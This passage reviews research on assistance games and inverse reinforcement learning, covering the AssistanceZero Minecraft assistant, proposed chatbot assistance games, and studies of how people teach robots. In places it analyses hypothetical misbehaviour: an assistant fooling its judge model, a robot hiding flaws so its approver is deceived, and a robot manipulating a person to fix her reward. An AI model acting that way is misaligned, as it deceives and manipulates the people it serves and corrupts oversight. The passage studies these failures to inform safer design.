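In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, tried the fixed-human approach on a far larger problem, building houses in the block-building game Minecraft. A person sees a house as a transparent blueprint and has to build it. The assistant works in the same space, a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells that each hold air or one of nine kinds of block, but it cannot see the blueprint. At each step, either can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The pair earn 1 point for every change that brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose 1 for every change that takes it further away. The blueprint is θ, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

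Some of the work requires very little knowledge of the blueprint. The assistant can dig out a foundation after watching the person mark its outline, but it needs precise information to add the final decorations. If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability p, placing it immediately adds an expected p − (1 − p) points, which is positive only if p is above one half.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely if high rewards tend to follow it over many games. They trained the assistant with a simulated builder, but it didn't help at all when they tested it with the same builder on houses it hadn't seen. They attribute this to noise in the reward, which is shared and so depends on the builder's actions as well as the assistant's. Even a sensible guess about a block can lose a point, and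 a game can last 1,500 steps. Early in training, the clearest signal is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing.

PPO did slightly better when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training term that encouraged it to place the right ones. They warn that this version no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from building so that it can do the work itself. The human and the assistant can share the goal of a finished house, but "that I place the blocks" is indexical, meaning that it refers to whoever holds the goal. By rewarding the assistant for a goal of this kind, the designers would have created the coffee problem themselves.

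Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by searching through possible continuations with the guidance of a neural network. AlphaZero knows what position each move leads to and who has won at the end. The Minecraft assistant knows neither the next state, which depends on the builder, nor the reward, which depends on the blueprint. Its network therefore predicts both. Given the history of the game so far, it produces

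- a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the reward still to come;
- for every cell, the probability of each kind of block in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the builder might take next.

The search picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has seldom tried. It draws a builder's action from the predicted probabilities and works out the resulting state. Then it estimates the reward by averaging over the possible blueprints:

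R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴿ) = Σ p̂(θ | h′) R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

Here h is the history so far, h′ is the history with the new actions added, and p̂ is the network's prediction. The search continues until it reaches a history it hasn't visited. The network then estimates the value from that point, and the algorithm uses the result to revise its estimates for the actions that led there.

A passive observer averages over θ in the same way when it acts, but its belief stays fixed. In this search, the belief depends on h′, so it changes with each action the imagined builder takes. The assistant can therefore plan around what it will learn later, as the robot does when it leaves the filling until Alice gets home.

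In training, the computer has the true blueprint and a record of what the simulated builder did. It can correct both predictions directly, without waiting for a noisy reward to reveal whether they were any good. The results over 1,000 test games were:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
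| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

After training, AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off its search and let the network choose actions by itself, so its advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation during the game. In a separate test, a version whose network had no memory of earlier steps was useless. This makes sense because the blocks the builder has placed and broken so far are the assistant's only evidence about the house.

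### Simulated builders and real ones

The assistant needs a realistic builder to train with. As Shah told TalkRL, one can't put a person into the training loop for a million games. He expected that an assistant trained with people for that long would work well with them, as long as it met a reasonable variety.

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. In half the sessions the person worked alone, and in the other half with an experienced player who couldn't see the blueprint. The researchers compared eight simulated builders. The two that simply maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and worked too fast, completing at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. Builders that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and the best of them completed only 41% in that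 time. The researchers chose a combination of the two, which searches for rewarding actions but favours those the imitator would choose, and which completed 75%.

With this builder, they compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on current commercial practice. One learned to predict the builder's next action without seeing the blueprint and acted when it was confident, much as GitHub Copilot completes a programmer's code. The other received further training to imitate the experienced human helper. The builder needed 245 actions alone, 240 and 241 with these two assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero. The second assistant had only nine sessions of human help to learn from, which made this a hard test for imitation.

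In a study that followed, sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. The researchers varied the order of these four builds so that experience wouldn't favour any condition, and they told participants nothing about the assistants. On a five-point scale, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0, with margins of 0.3 to 0.5. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had placed several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two, it would break the rest.

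So the result holds for real people as well as simulated ones, though almost a full point separates the assistant from a skilled human. The task also suits the theory unusually well. The participants knew θ exactly because they had the blueprint in front of them, whereas most people know less precisely what they want from an assistant.

### Whether the full game is necessary

Laidlaw and colleagues use a formal definition in which the human's policy depends only on the state (here, the building) and θ (the blueprint). Most of the simulated builders they trained also use earlier steps, because this predicts people's behavior better. But the method doesn't require any builder to work out what the assistant believes or plan how to teach it.

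*AssistanceZero* justifies the simpler definition by citing the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and θ. The corollary in that paper is weaker, because the optimal policy pair it describes also depends on the robot's belief. Suppose a builder can point to where she wants a window. She should point again if the assistant hasn't understood, and otherwise work on the roof. The building looks the same in both cases, so a builder who considers only the building and the blueprint can't tell which to do.

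AssistanceZero nevertheless builds about a quarter of the house, even though nobody solved for the human's half of the game. So a helper can be useful in this kind of task without a solution to the full game. This fits the paperclip game, which suggested that teaching adds little when ordinary competent work already reveals most of what the robot can use. Every block a person places is evidence about the house, and houses are regular enough that you can predict much of one wall from another. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one from a full game, so we don't know how much planned teaching would have added, or whether it would have narrowed the gap with the human helper.

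Their simulated builders may also have learned some teaching behavior from the people they imitate, since half of those people's sessions included a helper who couldn't see the blueprint. An imitator trained on the sessions with a helper predicted assisted building slightly better than one trained on solo sessions, with an error score of 2.06 against 2.15. This is only weak evidence that people built differently with a helper, because there were just nine sessions of each kind.

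A designer can also get closer to the full game by letting the stand-in for the human learn too. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), the assistant trained with another agent in the human's role. The assistant learned to infer which fruit its partner wanted, and the two learned to coordinate. In this experiment the coordination carried over to real people, although two agents that learn together might settle on a code that no person knows.

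Developers can also record people working with a finished assistant, fit a new human model to the recordings, and train the next assistant on it. The human model is fixed within each round of training, but over several rounds the people and the assistant adapt to each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a similar procedure as an approximate way to solve their game, in which the players take turns adopting a best response to each other's policy. The difference between a fixed human and a strategic one may therefore matter less in practice than in the definitions, as long as developers keep updating the human model.

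### Assistance games for chatbots

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the current method for training chat assistants. In RLHF, people judge a model's responses, and the developer trains the model to produce responses that they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues see two main drawbacks: a response can win approval by fooling the judge, and because RLHF usually rewards one response at a time, it does little to train the model to ask what the user meant and use the answer later.

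They outline an assistance game for language models in which the actions are chat messages and the state is the conversation so far. θ is a written description of a task, hidden from the assistant but shown to a second language model that plays the user. When the conversation ends, a third model uses the description to judge whether the assistant has completed the task. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program has to pass, some of them hidden even from the simulated user.

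An assistant in this game would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because an early question can raise the reward it receives at the end. It would also gain less from deceiving the user. If it persuaded the simulated user that a broken program worked, the program would still fail the hidden tests. But the assistant's reward is now the verdict of the third model, the judge, so it would gain by fooling that model if it could. Hidden tests are harder to fool, but they cover only what somebody thought to test.

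The proposal may also be more than is needed. Shah distinguished between how developers train a system and how it behaves in use, and said his argument for assistance was about the latter. Developers could use human feedback to train a model that asks when it is unsure and otherwise acts, or one that forms an estimate of what the user wants and then ignores further input. On this view, the finished model's behavior toward the user is what matters, and developers need not train it inside an assistance game to get that right.

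Some researchers are trying to build assistants that do not infer the human's hidden reward. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an overview of recent research, lists two examples: *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues, and the related *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. A person's empowerment is, roughly, how much her actions can affect what happens next. A coding assistant that aimed to increase it might write the routine parts of a program and stop where the user has a real choice to make. It would not need to estimate θ, so it would avoid the mistakes that a bad estimate causes. But it could not tell which options the user cares about, so it might preserve some that she will never want.

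## Whether people teach, and whether a robot should assume they do

The Minecraft assistant was useful even though nobody had worked out how people should teach it, so the case for solving the full game depends on how much planned teaching would add. Instructive demonstrations, which people choose partly to inform the robot, would have to work better than ordinary competent behaviour, and people would have to give them. The robot would also have to learn more by expecting instructive demonstrations than by taking behaviour at face value. Researchers have good evidence that instructive demonstrations help and that people give them when asked, but much weaker evidence that a robot should count on them.

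### A simulated teacher

The paperclip game proved only that a hint can sometimes help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also measured the benefit of teaching in a simulation on a two-dimensional grid. The human starts in the middle of the map and moves for the first half of the game while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random square and acts alone. Each map has 3 or 10 features. Each feature is a spot whose influence fades with distance, and the reward for a square is a weighted sum of these influences. Both players know where the spots are, but only the human knows the weights, which lie between −1 and 1.

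The robot runs maximum-entropy IRL, the method that Ziebart and colleagues used to predict taxi routes. It looks for weights that would lead a noisy demonstrator to collect, on average, the same feature totals as the person it has just watched. A human who knows this can work backwards. She calculates the totals the robot would expect from somebody with her weights, then picks the path τ that maximises

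φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) lists the feature totals along the path, so the first term is the reward she earns on the way. φ_θ lists the totals the robot expects from a person with weights θ, and the second term penalises the squared distance between the two lists. The number η sets how much reward she will give up to make herself understood. At η = 0 the rule produces an expert demonstration. The rule uses distance because the ideal penalty, the robot's later regret, takes a lot of computation.

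Suppose there are two good spots on either side of the start, worth 1 and 0.8 points per step, and the human has seven steps. An expert takes one step to reach the better spot and stays there for six, earning 6 points. But the robot expects a noisy person with these weights to spend three steps at the first spot and two at the second, so the squared distance between the expert's totals and the robot's expectation is 3² + 2² = 13. If she instead spends three steps at the first spot, crosses the middle and spends two at the second, she earns only 4.6 points but matches the expectation. Under the rule, this path scores higher whenever η is above 1.4/13, or about 0.11.

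Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show a similar contrast on one of their maps. The expert goes straight to the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns the location of that reward but little else. The instructive path visits both areas of high reward, which improves the robot's estimate of reward across the whole map.

They compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights. Their main measure was the robot's regret, meaning the reward it lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. They also measured how much the estimated rewards differed from the true ones, and how much the paths predicted from each differed. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, with both 3 and 10 features (p < 0.0001). The advantage on the two secondary measures was larger with 3 features, which the researchers took to mean that a simpler reward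 is easier to teach.

The advantage also depended on how competent the robot expected the human to be. Maximum-entropy IRL sets this with a parameter λ, which plays the same role as β in the laundry example. At λ = 0 the robot learns nothing. At a very high λ it expects the human to take the single best path, and many different rewards share the same best path. In the example with two spots, it would expect her to stay at the first spot whether the second was worth 0.8 or 0.1, so it couldn't learn which was true from any path she took. A moderately noisy person would spend more time at the second spot if it were worth 0.8, so a robot that expects some noise can learn from how long she stays there. Accordingly, regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ.

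The experiment used a simulated human and no real participants. The simulated human knew which algorithm the robot used and how much noise it assumed in her behaviour, which is more than most users know about any machine. The robot ran ordinary IRL throughout, so it interpreted her behaviour as if she were not teaching. The results therefore show that teaching can help such a robot, but they do not show that people teach this way or that a robot should assume they do.

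### What people do when asked to teach

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reported two online experiments with sixty people each. In both, some participants simply did a task and others had to show it to a partner.

The first task was to reach one of three goals on a grid. Some routes to one goal look, for much of the way, like routes to another. For two of the goals, each of which came up three times, people who were showing the task took the clearer route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for people just doing it. On the way to the third goal, people who were showing swerved more often than those just doing the task, perhaps to signal that they were now heading straight for it. The researchers' model of teaching had not predicted the swerving.

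The second task was closer to learning a reward function. Participants crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe, with no penalty, or dangerous, with a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. The researchers told all participants which colours were safe. They also told the showing group that another person would watch the demonstration and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the demonstrator's bonus.

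People who were showing the task visited a wider variety of coloured tiles than people who were just doing it, and they retraced their steps more often, averaging 1.38 revisits against 0.10. To show that orange and cyan were both safe, for example, someone might go back and forth across the border between them. A standard IRL algorithm with no model of teaching inferred the rewards better from these demonstrations than from those of people who were just doing the task.

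The two groups earned about the same number of points. Extra steps on safe tiles did not lower the score, so participants could teach without giving up any reward, unlike the human in the paperclip game. This experiment does not test whether people would give up reward to provide a hint, or whether they could judge when the hint was worth the lost reward.

In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), Ho, Littman and colleagues later showed the recordings to new participants. Each watched one of 464 demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. The researchers told some of these observers that the demonstrator was trying to show them the answer. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had really been trying to show the answer, and 1.14 times as high when the observer expected a lesson. So human learners benefit from expecting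 to be taught, but they benefit much more from the teaching itself. The researchers found no significant evidence that expecting a lesson helped less when the demonstrator wasn't teaching.

The detours people take when asked to show something look like deliberate communication rather than more erratic behaviour. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) tested this by fitting two models to each participant. In the first, the participant plans only for points, with some random error. In the second, the participant also plans for what an observer will come to believe. The second model explained the showing group's behaviour significantly better than the first, but it gave no significant improvement for the group that was just doing the task.

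People who try to teach may still do it badly. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, asked 80 people to teach a robot to cross the terrain of a foreign planet. Participants clicked on a starting square and the computer drew the best path from there, so the only skill involved was choosing where to start. The most informative starting points are usually those where two routes are almost equally good, because the robot then learns which one is better.

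Cakmak and Lopes asked all the participants to choose informative paths. Half also read a short explanation of what makes a path informative, which advised them to show every type of terrain and to start where the alternatives were also good. Cakmak and Lopes then calculated what share of the possible reward weights still fitted the demonstrations, where a smaller share means the robot has less left to learn.

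| Task | Best possible teachers, without advice | Best possible teachers, with advice | Share left, without advice | Share left, with advice | Lowest share achievable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ground costs the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Dark ground costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Two equal treasures | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
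| One treasure worth double | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

Only 5 of the 40 people without advice taught as well as possible, compared with 17 of 40 with advice. The five without advice seem to have done so on purpose, since one participant said they had tried to "involve as many crossroads as possible". The groups were small, and only the improvement on the high-penalty dark ground was statistically significant. Common mistakes included assuming that the longest path must be the most informative and starting very close to the goal.

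These results support an objection in Osa and colleagues' survey, which suggests that in more complicated robot tasks, a person may find it easier to give a nearly optimal demonstration than to teach optimally, because a teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task. Cakmak and Lopes removed the work of doing the task, and most people still didn't find the best lesson. Imperfect teaching can still help, though. In the tile experiment, the teachers weren't perfect either, but IRL learned more from them than from people who were just doing the task.

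A person also has to choose how to teach. *Show or Tell?* compared demonstrations with language in a teaching game where the teacher and the learner sometimes perceived things differently. These differences harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. This matters for a household robot because its sensors may miss things its owner takes for granted.

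All of these studies asked people to teach, and several paid them according to how well the learner did. They show that people can adapt their behaviour for a learner, but not how often they would do so for a robot at home. The Minecraft recordings are closer to that situation, but they gave only weak signs that people build differently with a helper.

### How teacher and learner can reason about each other

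A robot that expects the human to be teaching it can draw stronger conclusions from the same behaviour. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is forbidden, the human always takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a human who isn't thinking about the robot is equally likely to take either route.

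Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees her take the pavement. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third, that the grass is allowed. But if she knew the robot reasoned like this, and she wanted to tell it the grass was allowed, she would choose the grass more often, since that would settle the question. If the robot expects this, seeing her take the pavement becomes stronger evidence that the grass is forbidden, which gives her even more reason to use the grass when it is allowed.

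Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, turn this kind of reasoning into a pair of equations. The teacher chooses each demonstration in proportion to how strongly it would lead the learner to the right answer, and the learner applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the teacher does this. One can solve the equations by going back and forth between the two players. In the grass example, the first few rounds are:

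| Round | Chance that she takes the pavement when the grass is allowed | Robot's belief that the grass is allowed, after seeing her on the pavement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/7 |

Both numbers shrink towards zero. In the end she always walks on the grass when it is allowed, and the robot takes her walking on the pavement as a sign that the grass is not allowed. As in the block-stacking game, the two have arrived at a code without agreeing on one first.

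In an assistance game, the human wants a good outcome and cares about the robot's belief only as a means to that. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* adapts the reasoning accordingly. At each step, the robot chooses an action aᴿ, and the human sees it before choosing her own action aᴴ. She follows a Boltzmann rule,

π(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)),

and the robot updates its belief b by

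b′(θ) ∝ π(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) b(θ).

Q is the total reward the pair can expect if she takes that action. Unlike the Q in the laundry example, it depends on the robot's belief, because a robot that has understood her will help more later. The problem is therefore circular, since her choice depends on Q, Q depends on what the robot will believe afterwards, and that belief depends on how likely she was to make that choice. A solution is a fixed point, meaning a policy for her and an interpretation for the robot that each make sense given the other. The method works backwards from the last step of the game, finding such a fixed point at every step.

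The paper's example is a kitchen where the human wants either soup or salad. Salad needs spinach, and soup must not contain any. Suppose the robot is 80% sure she wants salad. She can chop the spinach or wait, and then the robot commits to a meal. The right meal is worth 1 point and the wrong one 0.

A robot running IRL assumes that the woman acts as if the robot already knew which recipe she wants. On that assumption, if she wants salad, she can just as well leave the spinach to the robot, so she is equally likely to wait or chop. If she wants soup, she will almost certainly wait. When the robot sees her wait, the probability it gives to soup rises only from 20% to about 33%, so it makes a salad.

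Now suppose both players expect waiting to mean soup and chopping to mean salad. A woman who wants salad will chop, because waiting would get her soup. With β = 5 she waits by mistake less than 1% of the time. If the robot sees her wait, it can therefore be 97% sure she wants soup, and it makes soup. The robot's interpretation gives her a reason to behave in the way that justifies it.

But, as in the lava game, there is also a worse fixed point, in which she picks at random, and the robot ignores her and makes salad. The pair get the right meal 80% of the time at this fixed point, compared with more than 99% at the first. The paper does not settle how a robot should choose between fixed points.

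In a larger version with four recipes, the pair's success depended heavily on how reliable the simulated human was:

| Human's reliability | IRL robot, human who ignores it | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, except when the human makes so many mistakes that neither approach does much better than guessing. But each column pairs a robot with the kind of human it was designed for, and in practice a robot may encounter a different kind.

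### When the robot expects a lesson and does not get one

Milli and Dragan compared the two possible mismatches. They call a human literal if she acts only for the task and pedagogic if she tries to inform a literal robot. A literal robot assumes a literal human, while a pedagogic robot (the pragmatic robot of the kitchen example) assumes a pedagogic one. If H₀ and R₀ are the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ are the pedagogic ones, and U is the payoff they share, then

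U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with her. The second holds because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. She doesn't have to be a perfect teacher, as long as her attempts to teach the literal robot don't make things worse. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. It follows that a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

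The block-stacking game shows what the mismatches can cost. A robot that expects teaching takes a block at the side to mean shape A, but a woman who wants B and acts as if alone puts her block there half of the time. If she wants A with probability 25%, the chances of ending up with the right shape are:

| | Robot expects no teaching | Robot expects teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman acts as if alone | 75% | 62.5% |
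| Woman teaches | 75% | 100% |

The robot that expects no teaching scores 75% in both cases because it always builds B.

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice. This is correct if the designer cares most about the worst case, which in the block game is 75% for the literal robot and 62.5% for the robot that expects teaching. But their ranking doesn't show which robot does better on average, because that depends on how many people teach. In the block game, the robot that expects teaching does better on average if more than a third of people teach, since it gains 25 percentage points with those who do and loses 12.5 with those who don't.

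To find out, Milli and Dragan gave each recorded demonstration from the tile experiment to both robots, which had to guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the theory predicts, the literal robot paired with people who were teaching did significantly better than the pedagogic robot paired with people who were just doing the task. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when both were paired with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant.

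The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers, so its reasoning was sound, but real teachers differed from its model of them. When Milli and Dragan fitted both models to each person, the literal model better described 89.7% of those who were just doing the task, while the pedagogic model better described only 70% of those who were teaching. An equal mix of the two models predicted the teaching group's behaviour far better than either model alone, but individuals varied a lot.

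This variation explains only part of the result. In simulations where 70% of the teachers followed the pedagogic model and the rest were literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed, but the pedagogic robot stayed ahead. People must also have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify. The swerving in the first experiment of *Showing versus Doing* is one habit that a reasonable model of teaching can miss.

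The mixed policy is a better model of people, but using it did not make the pedagogic robot any more accurate. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example, adapted here to a kitchen. Over nine evenings, a woman makes soup three times and salad six times. On soup evenings she peels carrots twice and waits once. On salad evenings she waits twice and chops spinach four times. One model of her gets all these proportions right. Another reverses the proportions for salad evenings, making waiting twice as likely as chopping, so it predicts her actions less well.

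The robot assumes that both meals are equally common. When it sees her wait, the accurate model leaves it undecided, while the inaccurate one makes it two-thirds sure that she wants salad. She wanted salad on two of the three evenings when she waited, so the worse predictor gives the better inference. This is only because its error happens to offset the robot's wrong assumption about how often she eats salad. The example still shows that a designer should test a human model by how well it helps the robot infer what people want, as well as by how well it predicts what they do.

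The pedagogic robot's weakness resembles that of a robot that expects too much competence from people. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. When a person makes a mistake, the probability that the robot's model assigns to that choice under her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the household in the laundry example had hung up its load by mistake, a robot that assumed β = 5 would have been much surer of the wrong answer than one that assumed β = 1.

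Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who cannot measure β to underestimate it rather than overestimate it. This is consistent with the 2016 finding that a middle value of λ works best. The simulated human in that experiment taught well, so a robot that expected too much noise learned less from her demonstrations than it could have. Ghosal and colleagues also suggest measuring β in advance by asking people to demonstrate a reward the robot already knows. A designer could also use these demonstrations to measure how much a person teaches, although the failure of the mixed policy suggests that knowing this may not be enough.

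For now, a robot that does not assume people are teaching looks like the better default for new users, though it still benefits if they do teach. Milli and Dragan propose that designers put more effort into making robots easy to teach, even if the robots must be simpler. In Cakmak and Lopes's study, a few sentences of advice more than tripled the number of people who taught as well as possible.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

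The tile recordings cannot show what would happen if people got used to the robot, because each demonstrator was teaching another person and never saw what that person had learned. Someone who shares a kitchen with a robot can see it start on the wrong meal and do something different the next day. The mutual reasoning in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* might describe people poorly on their first day with the robot and quite well after a month.

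A decisive experiment would have people cook with a robot over many sessions, each time choosing a meal without telling the robot what it is. The researchers would randomly assign each person a robot that assumes people teach or one that doesn't, after fitting both robots' models of human behavior to data from other people. They would tell half of the participants that the robot was learning from them. Some hints would require extra time or ingredients and others wouldn't, to test whether people give the more demanding hints when the benefit is large enough. The researchers would score the meals and subtract a penalty for the time and ingredients used on hints, because a robot that guesses the recipe perfectly doesn't help if the person has to spend too long giving it hints.

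If the robot that expects teaching did better from the first session, designers could build in that assumption. If it started behind the robot that takes people literally but overtook it as people learned how it interpreted them, a robot should begin by taking people literally and increasingly expect teaching as they gain experience. If the literal robot stayed ahead even with experienced users, there would be little reason to make household robots expect teaching, however well such robots do with simulated teachers.

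## What the two-player game kept from single-agent inverse reinforcement learning and what it changed

Whether people teach is part of a wider question about how a person's behaviour depends on her reward. IRL assumes an answer to that question, and the 2016 game also assumes one. The game kept several other assumptions too:

| Feature | Single-agent IRL | The 2016 game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose reward the robot pursues | Left open; often its own copy of the learned reward | The human's |
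| Whether the robot acts while it learns | No | Yes |
| What counts as good human behaviour | Doing the task as if alone | Whatever earns the most together with the robot, including teaching |
| The robot's reason to ask or defer | None | Her answers and refusals help it earn reward for her |
| Number of people | One | One |
| The reward parameter θ | Fixed, and the human knows it | Fixed, and the human knows it |
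| Possible rewards | Given in advance, often with a prior | Given in advance, with a prior |
| State of the world | Both see it | Both see it |
| Link from reward to behaviour | Assumed | Assumed |

The game changed the first four features and kept the other five. Much of the criticism of it is about the ones it kept.

### People whose choices fit no reward

In an optimal policy pair, the robot assumes that the human plays optimally, apart from occasional random errors. But people also make systematic mistakes. In 2016, researchers discussing the game found three cases in which such mistakes would mislead a robot even if its model of the world were correct and its candidate reward functions included the right one.

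In one case, a woman's preferences run in a circle. Offered two options, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. People sometimes choose like this among risky prospects. Offered all three, she picks A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The robot decides what to offer, and it considers two reward functions equally likely:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ₀ | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| θ₁ | 0 | 5 | 10 |

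Offering all three carries a 1-point penalty. If the robot expects the human to take whatever her reward function ranks highest, then offering B and C is worth 10, offering all three is worth 9, and offering A with one of the others is worth 7.5. So it offers B and C. She picks B, and the robot concludes that θ₀ is right.

Under noisy rationality with β = 1, that one choice favours θ₀ by about 148 to 1. But if the robot had offered all three options six times, and she had picked C three times, B twice and A once, her choices would have favoured θ₁ by exactly the same odds. The robot's conclusion depends on which options it offered, and it chose those options to save a point. It also has no reason to offer A and B, because both reward functions make A worthless, even though her choosing A would have been the clearest sign that neither function describes her.

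In another case, the woman wants to solve a hard puzzle but needs a hint. The robot could solve the puzzle itself. Because it assumes that she plays optimally, it must treat her as able to solve the puzzle too, so when she gives up, it concludes that she doesn't want to solve it. If giving a hint reduces the reward even slightly, the robot never gives one.

In the last case, which involves manipulation, a robot builds houses and the woman either approves each one or has it torn down. If the robot leaves any flaws in plain view, she approves 80% of the houses. It can also hide flaws so well that she never finds them. An honest house that she approves is worth 10 points, and any house that she tears down is worth 0. The robot doesn't know how she feels about deception. A deceptive house that she approves is worth −100 if she hates deception (θ₀) and 11 if she loves it (θ₁).

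An honest house is worth 8 points on average. If the robot considers θ₀ and θ₁ equally likely, a deceptive one is worth 5.5, because an optimal human would tear it down under θ₀ and approve it under θ₁. But the robot would also learn from her decision which is true, and under θ₁ it could then gain 3 extra points on every later house. Building a deceptive house therefore loses an expected 2.5 points now and gains an expected 1.5 on each later house, so it is worthwhile if the robot will build at least two more. But a real person can't see the flaws, so she approves the house, and the robot concludes that she enjoys being deceived and keeps deceiving her.

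A defender of the game can reply that the robot doesn't have to assume an optimal human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that many IRL algorithms amount to best responses to different human policies, and a robot can also choose a best response to a policy with circular preferences or blind spots. If the house-building robot knows that the human approves every deceptive house, it learns nothing about θ from her approval. A deceptive house is then worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 100 = −44.5, so the robot builds honestly. Assistants that take the human's policy as given work this way. Their designer must know how people with each possible reward would behave, including the mistakes they would make.

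### Telling a mistake from a preference

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough for the robot to learn people's mistakes too. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and biases. They assume that the robot already knows her policy π perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn from watching her, and they ask which pairs of p and R satisfy p(R) = π.

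Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. Take the household that uses the rack in ordinary weather and the dryer in a damp week. At least three pairs fit:

- θ = 2, with a planner that picks the best action;
- the same reward with every sign reversed, with a planner that picks the worst action;
- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that follows the household's routine whatever it wants.

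A robot that assumed a rational household could narrow down θ by observing the damp week, but those observations can't distinguish these pairs, because the pairs predict the same behaviour in all weather. A robot that accepted the reversed reward and maximised it would do the opposite of what the household wants, running the dryer in ordinary weather and using the rack in the damp week.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and they argue that it doesn't help. Given any pair that fits, a few more lines of code can work out the policy and attach it to a reward of zero, so the zero-reward pair is always close to the simplest available. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, which makes the reversed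 pair about as simple as the true one. An accurate description of somebody's biases, by contrast, is long. (In a contrived programming language the true pair could be the shortest, so the argument assumes a reasonable language.)

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a robot needs "normative assumptions" about the human's reward or planner, which can't be deduced from observation. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. People evidently share others, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. So inference is still possible, but designers have to supply some of the assumptions. Letting the robot ask questions doesn't remove this need, because the answers are also behaviour, and a planner that always lies can fit them as well as one that tells the truth.

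Armstrong applies the result to the game in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. He considers a robot whose first action may be manipulative, such as drugging the human or feeding her effective propaganda. She then pursues one reward if left alone and another if manipulated. The robot could disregard what she does after being manipulated if it knew which actions were manipulative, but it can't learn that from behaviour alone. As in Armstrong's heroin example, it could also attribute to her a compound reward, "the first if left alone, the second if manipulated". The robot then appears only to be learning what she wants, but in practice it chooses her reward with its first action.

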